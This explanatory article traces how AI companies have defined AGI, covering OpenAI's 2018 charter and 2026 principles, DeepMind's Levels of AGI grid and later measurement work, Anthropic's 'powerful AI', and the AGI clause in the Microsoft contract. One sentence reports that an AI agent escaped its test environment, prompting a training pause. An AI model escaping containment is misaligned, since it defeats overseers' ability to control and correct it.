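# How AI companies have defined AGI, and why they are accused of moving the goalposts

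## OpenAI's charter definition and what became of it, 2018 to 2026

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do a very wide range of mental tasks at about human level or above. People disagree about how wide the range must be, which humans set the level, and who decides that a machine has reached it. The dispute matters in practice because some of the largest AI companies name AGI as their purpose. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. It has since put the term into its mission, its promises to the public and, for some years, its contract with Microsoft. It has also defined the term in more than one way, and critics accuse it and its rivals of moving the goalposts.

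### Where the term came from

*Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by the University of Maryland researcher Mark Gubrud, contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". The paper is about how new technologies might destabilise relations between armed states. Gubrud used the term to mean machines that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

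The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 and wanting a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He was never quite satisfied with the name, because he thought no real system would be totally general and nobody had a clear idea of what intelligence is outside abstract mathematics.

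In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term AGI as a reaction to projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue, which mastered one task and, in the eyes of some researchers, lost sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in the field at the time, thought the term was pejorative because it implied that everybody else was doing lesser work. On either account, AGI named a kind of research, and it did not need a precise threshold until companies began to attach promises to it.

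### What the accusation alleges

To move the goalposts is to change the test for success after seeing results. At least four different acts go under that name.

The oldest way to move the goalposts is to raise the test. When programs beat people at chess and then at Go, observers tended to stop counting those games as signs of intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks lowering the test is the more common fault today. In Musser's view, the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart, whereas the leading labs are now trying to erase it. A company can also swap the test for one that measures something else, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly did when their contract tied AGI to profits. Or it can drop the test and talk about another goal, such as superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best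 humans at nearly all mental tasks.

It matters which change to the definition a critic means, because companies have different incentives. A company that wants to announce that it has achieved AGI benefits from an easier definition, while one that will owe somebody something once it reaches AGI benefits from a stricter definition, or from no longer mentioning it.

Some revisions to the definition of AGI are legitimate. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with physical objects, and then narrowed again to what a person can do at a computer connected to the internet. This may have been a sensible narrowing of the subject, or people may have made the test easier because machines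 were failing it. A revision is legitimate if the people making it announce and explain it before the results are in, much as medical researchers register what a trial will measure before they see the data.

Timing is the hardest of these conditions to meet because new AI results arrive every month. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, raised the point about OpenAI's revised safety framework rather than about AGI. Bogen told Fortune (2025) that it would be troubling if companies gave particular risks a lower priority in their own guidelines just as AI systems were getting closer to posing them.

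### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the aim less specifically, as making machines smarter than people.

The definition is hard to apply, but it usefully avoids the question of whether a machine thinks or is conscious, and it refers to something outsiders could in principle observe. It also had a precedent in the "employment test" that the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which would count machines as human-level once they could do the jobs people do.

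OpenAI did not specify how long a system must work without human intervention to count as "highly autonomous", so the threshold could be ten minutes or a month. The plural "systems" is also ambiguous. It arguably covers a thousand specialised programs that together outperform people at most work, even if none of them is general.

"Outperform humans" does not specify whether the comparison is with the average worker, the typical professional or the best expert alive, or whether it is based on quality, speed or cost. After using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, Goertzel recently told Musser that it did nothing he could not do on his own but did it faster. An employer paying by the hour might call that outperforming, but Goertzel thinks the model still lacks a creative spark and does not call it AGI.

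"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not specify whether to count jobs, wages or tasks. Take an invented economy of 100 workers, in which 60 cooks, carers and builders earn $30,000 a year each and 40 office staff earn $90,000 each. A system that outperforms all the office staff and nobody else has beaten humans at only 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for two-thirds of the wages ($3.6 million out of $5.4 million), so it is AGI only if work is measured by wages. A system that does nine-tenths of the tasks in every job better than the person who holds it, but needs that person for the remaining tenth, qualifies if tasks are counted, even though it has not taken over any job.

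"Economically valuable work" does not exclude physical work, and a great deal of paid work is physical. Counting it means AGI has to wait for capable robots, while leaving it out excludes most of the workers in the invented economy above. Unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, is valuable to any economy but has no wage to measure it by. Researchers at Google DeepMind later objected to economic definitions on broader grounds. Which work is valuable also changes over time, because once software does a job almost for nothing, that job commands little money, and the valuable work is whatever employers still pay people to do. OpenAI did not say which year's economy to use. If AGI is judged against today's economy, the test could become harder to meet as machines improve, even if the wording stays the same, whereas the 2018 economy would provide a fixed standard.

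The charter is a little clearer on whether a system must actually be doing the work or only be able to. OpenAI wrote separately of "building AGI" and of its influence over "AGI's deployment", which suggests that a system could qualify before anyone put it to use. Still, it is hard to show that a machine outperforms nurses or site managers without trying it in their jobs.

### The promise to stop and assist

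The definition's looseness mattered because OpenAI had made commitments that depended on it. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build beneficial AGI.

The most unusual commitment followed from that last idea. OpenAI feared that the late stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be agreed case by case, but OpenAI gave as a typical trigger a "better-than-even chance" that the other project would succeed within two years. A leading project can't slow down without risking its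 lead when a rival is close behind, and a rival that stops competing and helps instead removes that pressure.

Every ambiguity in the definition also makes this trigger ambiguous. Suppose a rival looked likely to outperform most office workers within two years but had almost no robots. OpenAI would have to help that rival if work is measured by total pay, but not if it is measured by the number of workers. OpenAI named no outside judge, so it would decide for itself what AGI meant, how likely the rival was to succeed, and whether the rival's values were good enough. The promise also applied only when another project was ahead, so it would not apply if OpenAI could say it had reached AGI first.

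For some years the company nonetheless cited the promise as evidence of good faith. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI listed it, along with a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit, as a safeguard meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since changed that structure. Fortune (2026) reported that the nonprofit holds a 26% stake after the restructuring, though OpenAI says the nonprofit still governs the business.

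### "Generally smarter than humans"

The 2023 essay opens with a different definition of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out autonomy, work and economic value. The same words were still on OpenAI's *About* page in November 2026.

The two wordings can come apart. Imagine a system that answers questions in law, medicine, mathematics and history better than almost any person, and reasons well about problems it has never met, but only when somebody asks. It forgets each conversation when it ends, cannot carry a project through the week and has no body. Most people would grant that it is generally smarter than humans. It fails the charter definition twice over, since it is not highly autonomous and most paid work consists of more than answering questions. (The reverse is possible too: a fleet of machines, each trained for one trade, might outperform people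 at most paid work while none of them could learn a new trade.)

OpenAI kept both definitions rather than replacing one with the other. In a letter to California's attorney general defending its restructuring plans, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI in the charter's words and cited the charter. Since 2023 the company has had an exacting definition for formal use and an easier one for general readers, and it has not explained how they relate. This is less than moving the goalposts, but it does leave OpenAI free to choose between the two definitions.

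OpenAI also wrote in the essay that the first AGI "will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence". This may well be true, but it fits poorly with the charter. The charter's promise takes effect when somebody comes close to AGI, so it needs a point that people can recognise.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Journalists immediately compared them with the charter. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, gave the most widely repeated figures: AGI appears 12 times in the 2018 charter and twice in the 2026 principles. Those counts are correct, and the newer text is more than twice as long.

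*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions AGI twice, once in the mission, which is still to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts". It does not define the term, and it omits the charter's promise to stop competing and assist. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times have to solve serious safety problems jointly with states, international bodies and rival developers "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a pause in a wider range of circumstances than the charter covered. But it is a forecast, whereas the charter made a commitment. It specifies no trigger, and OpenAI could collaborate without having to stop competing.

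Critics read the new text as quietly downgrading AGI. In *Their principles*, caput wrote that AGI had been the whole reason for OpenAI's existence and "now it’s downgraded to the footnote". Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described AGI as a holy grail that OpenAI had "rhetorically defused" while turning to questions of power and economics. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* said the principles also served as a rationale for the company's more unconventional business moves. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed to the lost promise and noted that OpenAI was by then competing closely with Anthropic, a rival with about the same valuation.

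In the fifth principle, Altman defends OpenAI by arguing that the only way to meet an unpredictable future is to update positions as the company learns. He promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". His example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI was once afraid to release in full. He now considers the worry misplaced, but says it taught the company to release its systems step by step. In a blog post that month, which Desmarais quotes, Altman had also given a reason for playing down AGI itself. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring.

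The defence is reasonable as a general policy, and Altman did publish the principles openly under his own name. But he did not follow that policy for the change that matters most. *Our principles* does not mention the charter, list what had changed or explain why it leaves out the promise to stop and assist. The timing is also poor, since a promise to help a rival requires the most sacrifice when a serious rival exists.

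The word count, by contrast, is weak evidence. OpenAI did not replace the charter definition in April 2026, and the charter was still on its website on 16 August. When the company claimed in September that Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) still gave the charter's wording as OpenAI's definition. The company has neither repeated nor withdrawn the promise attached to that definition, so it is unclear whether it still considers itself bound. OpenAI evidently works from the newer text now. Its public policy agenda of 3 June (OpenAI, 2026) described its work as "guided by five core principles" and linked to Altman's post.

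Five days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that one of the company's three main goals was to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", without defining the term. The phrase fits the charter badly, because a personal AGI is a tool that a person uses, and they wrote in the same post that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". They also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed.

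In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed worry about a race to AGI and promised to step aside on its own. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race they could not safely slow alone, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though all three remained competitors.

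The latest version dates from 30 November 2026, when OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before any lab passes each threshold. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its advantage over "most economically valuable work" is that a lab can simply compute it. They also pointed out that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would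 check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

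## Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" and other companies' yardsticks, 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, proposed a set of grades for AGI instead of a single threshold. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated AI systems on how well they perform compared with people and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel two decades earlier, was one of the eight authors. They revised the paper for a machine-learning conference in 2024, adding Google's Gemini to the systems they rated.

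### Nine earlier definitions

Morris and colleagues began by reviewing nine existing definitions. Some depend on what goes on inside the machine. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" is a computer that really has a mind, but nobody has an agreed way to check for one. Gubrud's definition compares AI with the brain, and the success of language models suggests that an AI doesn't need to work like a brain. Alan Turing's test avoids the problem because it depends only on whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. In practice it mostly shows how easy people are to fool, and language models have already passed some versions of it.

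Legg and Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which leaves open which tasks and which people. Murray Shanahan added that it must be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said AGI should be flexible and reliable, and proposed five trials that included understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Morris and colleagues liked the idea of including trials in a definition, but doubted that passing these five would be enough. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues thought this test was too narrow and that rewarding AI for making money was risky. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of 2023 already were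 AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that being able to attempt many tasks matters little if the system often gets the answers wrong.

"Levels of AGI" praises OpenAI's charter definition, which tests for "economically valuable work", for focusing on what a system can do and for pointing to something measurable. Its main objection is that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. It also objects that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value, and that law, ethics or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use. This second objection is weaker, since OpenAI probably did not mean that a system must already be at work to qualify.

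### Six principles

"Levels of AGI" draws six principles for a good definition from this review. The definition should be based on capabilities rather than processes, because consciousness and human-like understanding are hard to detect and may not be needed. It should also require both generality and performance, since either is easy to achieve without the other. A pocket calculator, for example, performs extremely well but only at arithmetic.

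"Levels of AGI" says that a definition of AGI should cover cognitive tasks but not require physical ones. Robotics lagged behind cognitive AI, and the paper treats a body as adding to a system's generality without being essential. It does require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for everything people will want from it.

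"Levels of AGI" also says that a definition should depend on what a machine can do, whether or not it has been deployed, so that a regulator's delay doesn't change whether it counts as AGI. The machine should be tested on tasks people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than the usual benchmarks. The definition should also describe several stages instead of one endpoint. This idea was modelled on the standard levels for self-driving cars, which let regulators and engineers discuss a car that drives itself on motorways without arguing over whether it is truly autonomous.

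### The grid

The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns, one for systems that do a clearly defined task and one for systems that do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Human workers reached through software, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
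| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson, image question-answering systems such as PaLI, Jigsaw's toxicity detectors; leading language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
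| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging AGI". They judged these systems already Competent at short essays and simple programming but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They thought Level 2, "Competent AGI", best matched what most people had meant by AGI, and warned that reaching it might bring rapid social change.

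"Levels of AGI" does not always follow its own thresholds. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system makes better pictures than most people can draw, although the paper's rule is to compare systems with people who can draw. It also matches OpenAI's charter definition to Level 4 without explaining why. An employer might well replace an average worker with a system that is only better than average, which would be Level 2.

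"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 0 people do everything themselves. At level 1 AI is a tool for small chores, such as checking grammar, and at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarising a pile of documents. It is an equal collaborator at level 3, an expert that leads while people give guidance at level 4, and an agent that acts on its own at level 5. The paper argues that greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A learner driver, for example, needs an ordinary car even when driverless ones exist. The paper predicts that full autonomy will become likely only with Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, and lists misalignment (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and concentration of power among its risks. Under OpenAI's charter, by contrast, a system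 that is not "highly autonomous" can't be AGI, however able it is.

### How many tasks are "most"?

A system earns a level by reaching that level's threshold on "most" cognitive tasks. Suppose testers pick ten tasks, and a system scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six of them and at the 30th percentile on the other four. If "most" means more than half, the system is Expert AGI, Level 3. If "most" means nine tasks in ten, the four weak scores reduce it to Emerging AGI, Level 1, the same grade as the original ChatGPT. It can't be Level 2 under any reading of "most", because it has no middling scores.

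The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the testers add two tasks on which the system scores at the 30th percentile, it is strong on six out of twelve, which is exactly half. It then drops to Level 1 even on the lenient reading, although the system itself has not changed. A company that wanted the higher grade could get it back by counting programming in two languages as two tasks.

Morris and colleagues knew about this gap. They proposed no benchmark, partly because they wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to help design one, and they called the required share of tasks an open research question. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. By that standard, the system in the example would be Level 1. But elsewhere they wrote that passing "the majority" of a benchmark could be enough to reach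 a level, which would make the system Level 3.

"Levels of AGI" also proposes a "living" benchmark, to which testers would keep adding new tasks. This is sensible, because developers eventually train their systems on any fixed test. But testers would be making the test harder after seeing results, and critics could fairly call that moving the goalposts unless the rules for adding tasks were settled beforehand.

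### Whether grades answer the accusation

Grades make some kinds of goalpost-moving easier to spot. The percentiles were published before any system came near them, so a company that used to mean Level 4 by AGI and now means Level 2 has visibly lowered its standard. Grades also ease some of the disagreement over whether AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig can be right about Emerging AGI even if, as their critics say, nobody had built Competent AGI.

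The grid's drawback is that it labels every general system from Level 1 to Level 4 a kind of "AGI". In 2023, any company with a decent chatbot could have cited a leading lab's paper, left out the word "Emerging", and announced that it had achieved AGI. It could then make the same announcement at Levels 2, 3 and 4. The grid therefore helps only if people state the level whenever they use the term, which executives rarely do in interviews.

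### What DeepMind has meant by AGI since

DeepMind's safety researchers did state the level they were planning for in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It was Level 4, a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They called this level "Exceptional" rather than "Virtuoso", its name in the 2024 version of the grid, but kept the same threshold. They found it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030.

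Level 4 is far above the level that the 2023 paper treated as the usual meaning of AGI. Planning for a stronger system was the cautious choice, because the purpose was to prepare for severe harm, and Morris and colleagues had expected the most extreme risks at Levels 4 and 5. It therefore isn't the kind of raised bar that critics complain of. But a reader who saw only "AGI by 2030" would not know how strong a system the researchers had in mind.

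Legg set a lower bar in a 2025 Google DeepMind podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*. He defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He argued that a higher minimum would exclude many people, whom we regard as generally intelligent. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can achieve, including new physical theories and great symphonies, and superintelligence would go well beyond that. He admitted that every definition of superintelligence he had tried had serious problems.

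Legg also described a test for minimal AGI. The system would first attempt a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which typical human performance is known, and failing any one would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and it cannot. If the team found none, Legg would accept that the system was AGI for practical purposes.

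This is stricter than the grid on breadth, because it replaces "most" with "all". It is easier on depth, because it compares AI with what people typically manage, not with people who have a particular skill. Opponents choose the tasks, so a company can't pick flattering ones. People could still argue over what is typical, but it would be much harder for a company to pass by accident or by careful wording. Legg has at least been consistent about the basic idea. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he also defined AGI by the sorts of cognitive things people can do.

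Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, asks for much more. At Davos in early 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". He said the system would have to be able to produce a new theory on the scale of general relativity, or a new genre of art, and that solving a hard mathematical problem would not be enough. He also included physical intelligence of the kind athletes have, which the 2023 paper expressly did not require.

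Kantrowitz objected that such a system would be superintelligent. Hassabis said it would not, because individual humans have done each of these things. But no single human has done all of them. A machine that matched Einstein at physics, Mozart at music and a professional athlete at sport would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, and would rank near the top of the grid.

In the same interview, Hassabis rejected Sam Altman's suggestion that the world had more or less passed AGI. He said AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain" and that there had always been a scientific definition. But his own colleagues had found nine definitions in 2023, and he and Legg use different ones. Still, his high bar was not a response to recent progress. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes an earlier interview in which he wanted consistent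 performance across all cognitive tasks, and lists generating new hypotheses among the abilities he thought were missing.

Hassabis's forecast has changed. At Davos he put AGI five to ten years away. Later in 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) took this as a change of attitude to AGI, but also reported that Hassabis still required original thought and the full range of human cognition. His definition seems to have stayed the same, so the new forecast does not appear to move the goalposts.

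Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein test" for originality. As 程 describes it, developers would give an AI only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. The test is appealing because the answer can't be in the training data, but it would be hard to run because there is far less text from before 1901 to train on. Nearly every human would fail it, and a pass would show brilliance in physics without showing much about generality.

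The differences between the two men also make their forecasts hard to compare. Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and, as The Decoder reported, expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His forecast for full AGI was roughly in line with the five to ten years Hassabis gave at Davos, even though 2028 sounds much sooner. Legg said on the podcast that he often finds people with different timelines are simply using different definitions.

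### DeepMind's attempt at a measurement

In March 2026, DeepMind researchers took up the measurement work that the 2023 paper had left undone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divided cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

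Testers would give an AI and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the AI beats on each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both tasks and results. The result is a profile of ten scores. A score below the human median on even one faculty counts as a significant weakness, so the six strong results in the earlier example would no longer obscure the four weak ones.

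The human comparison group has changed, however. The 2023 grid compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system at the 30th percentile of accountants would probably beat most of that sample at accounting. The same performance can therefore earn a much higher percentile under the 2026 method, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The researchers chose this sample to capture the range of human ability while testing knowledge that people usually gain through schooling.

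DeepMind's ten-faculty framework sets no threshold for AGI. It describes a system above the median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real-world settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten as able to match almost anyone in the sample. It doesn't treat creativity as a separate faculty, because judging the quality of something truly new is so subjective. It therefore measures creativity, the quality Hassabis cares about most, only indirectly. Good tests were also lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build some.

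In September 2026, Legg and Hassabis endorsed a common definition of AGI when they and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal version, and it drops the athletic requirement. The definition doesn't commit Google, since the institute tells readers not to take its essays as the company's official view.

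Legg also used the launch to dispute OpenAI's claim that the AGI era had begun. He doubted that its GPT-6 Astra model met even OpenAI's own definition, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), and he still gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028. DeepMind's leaders have thus not used the grid to claim AGI, though it would have been easy to do so. They have been inconsistent about how high the bar is, but none of their versions would have let them claim AGI early.

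### OpenAI's five tiers and Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown staff its own five-tier scale: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate, agents that can act for a user over several days, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI placed itself on the first tier, close to the second.

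These tiers describe kinds of work rather than percentiles, which makes them easy to picture but hard to apply. A system could act as an agent for days and do it badly. It could also help with an invention before anyone would trust it to run errands alone, which would put it on the fourth tier but not the third. None of the five tiers was labelled AGI, although an AI that can run an organisation comes close to the charter's wording.

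Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prefers to avoid the term. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AGI an imprecise term that carried science-fiction baggage and hype. He wrote instead of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have no body, but it could use a computer in every way a remote worker can, carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, and control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

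Amodei's description of powerful AI still relies on "smarter" and "most", so it shares some of the charter's vagueness. But outsiders can check how long a system works unaided, how fast it runs and how many copies a company can afford. Amodei also published the description before he had such a system to sell. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

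## The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had legal force, unlike the DeepMind grades and Amodei's description of powerful AI. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft to help pay for computing power. Because the licence covered only technology that came before AGI, the companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. The terms that dealt with this became known as the AGI clause, and the companies rewrote them repeatedly before dropping them in April 2026.

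### The 2019 licence

The clause was meant to prevent one profit-seeking company from having sole control of a technology that might change the world, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, described a stricter version when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He recalled that any for-profit arm would have a profit limit and would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

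The contract stayed private until that trial, when it became an exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short news item, quotes the 36-page agreement as defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's definition is the same except that it has "systems" instead of "a system", so a collection of specialised programs might satisfy the charter but not a literal reading of the contract. Otherwise the contract has the same ambiguities as the charter.

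OpenAI's nonprofit board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after that point (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Microsoft had no seat on the board, which could therefore end Microsoft's claim to all future models by applying a vague definition. Few people worried about this in 2019, but by 2025, The Decoder reported, the clause that "everyone laughed at" had become a major obstacle between the companies.

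### "Sufficient AGI", 2023

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, and the companies added a financial test for AGI. The test became public only in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" it owed to Microsoft and its other early investors. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

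The figure comes from OpenAI's structure at the time, which capped what early investors could earn. In a 2019 email published by GeekWire, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and so neither very constraining nor very altruistic. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported, from documents disclosed in court, that by early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested. The new test was probably meant to prevent OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before OpenAI could pay it in full.

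The $100 billion test concerned what OpenAI's technology could earn. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI did not need to have earned the profits for the clause to take effect, so it could pass while making heavy losses if it showed that its newest system was capable of earning them. Many readers instead took the test to mean that AGI would arrive when OpenAI had made $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* encouraged this reading by pointing out that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029, so reaching the threshold could take many years.

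The profit test was reportedly added to the charter definition, which stayed in the contract. Reports differ on how the two fitted together. According to the 2024 accounts, a system had to outperform humans at most valuable work and also be able to generate the profits. According to the 2025 account, "sufficient AGI" expanded the original clause and had the separate consequence of ending Microsoft's exclusive rights. If these were separate triggers, the board alone might still have been able to declare ordinary AGI, with narrower effects. The companies have not published the 2023 wording, so this remains unclear.

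OpenAI's board would still decide whether sufficient AGI had been reached, but Microsoft had to approve its method. This gave Microsoft a good deal of protection, because judging the ability to earn $100 billion requires a forecast based on assumptions about prices, costs and competitors.

The threshold may also have risen automatically. A footnote in Microsoft's January 2023 board memo showed its return increasing by 20% a year from 2025, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. If that increase applied to the cap on Microsoft's return, the cap would have risen from $92 billion to about $110 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in 2026. OpenAI would then have needed a more lucrative system each year to meet the same definition, under terms both companies had agreed to in advance.

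A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed until 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, the clause was much less of a threat to Microsoft than people supposed. But Microsoft spent much of 2025 trying to remove the clause, and Nadella testified that Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI technology only in that year's restructuring.

### Whether AGI had become a sum of money

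The obvious objection is that OpenAI had redefined a scientific goal as a return for investors. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* contrasted the long debate over what AGI means with a secret agreement that defined it by an amount of profit. Profit is the wrong measure, because a company might earn $100 billion over some years from a popular, ad-supported chatbot that doesn't outperform people at most jobs. A far more capable system might earn almost nothing if rivals sold equally good ones at cost.

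The reply is that a definition in a contract serves a different purpose from a scientific one. Two companies with opposed interests need a test that both can check, and Willison points out that an agreement that depends on when AGI arrives needs something more concrete than the charter's wording. This is a good reason to add a number, but a weaker defence of the number the companies chose, because it refers to profits a system might be able to earn, which accountants can't check the way they check profits already earned.

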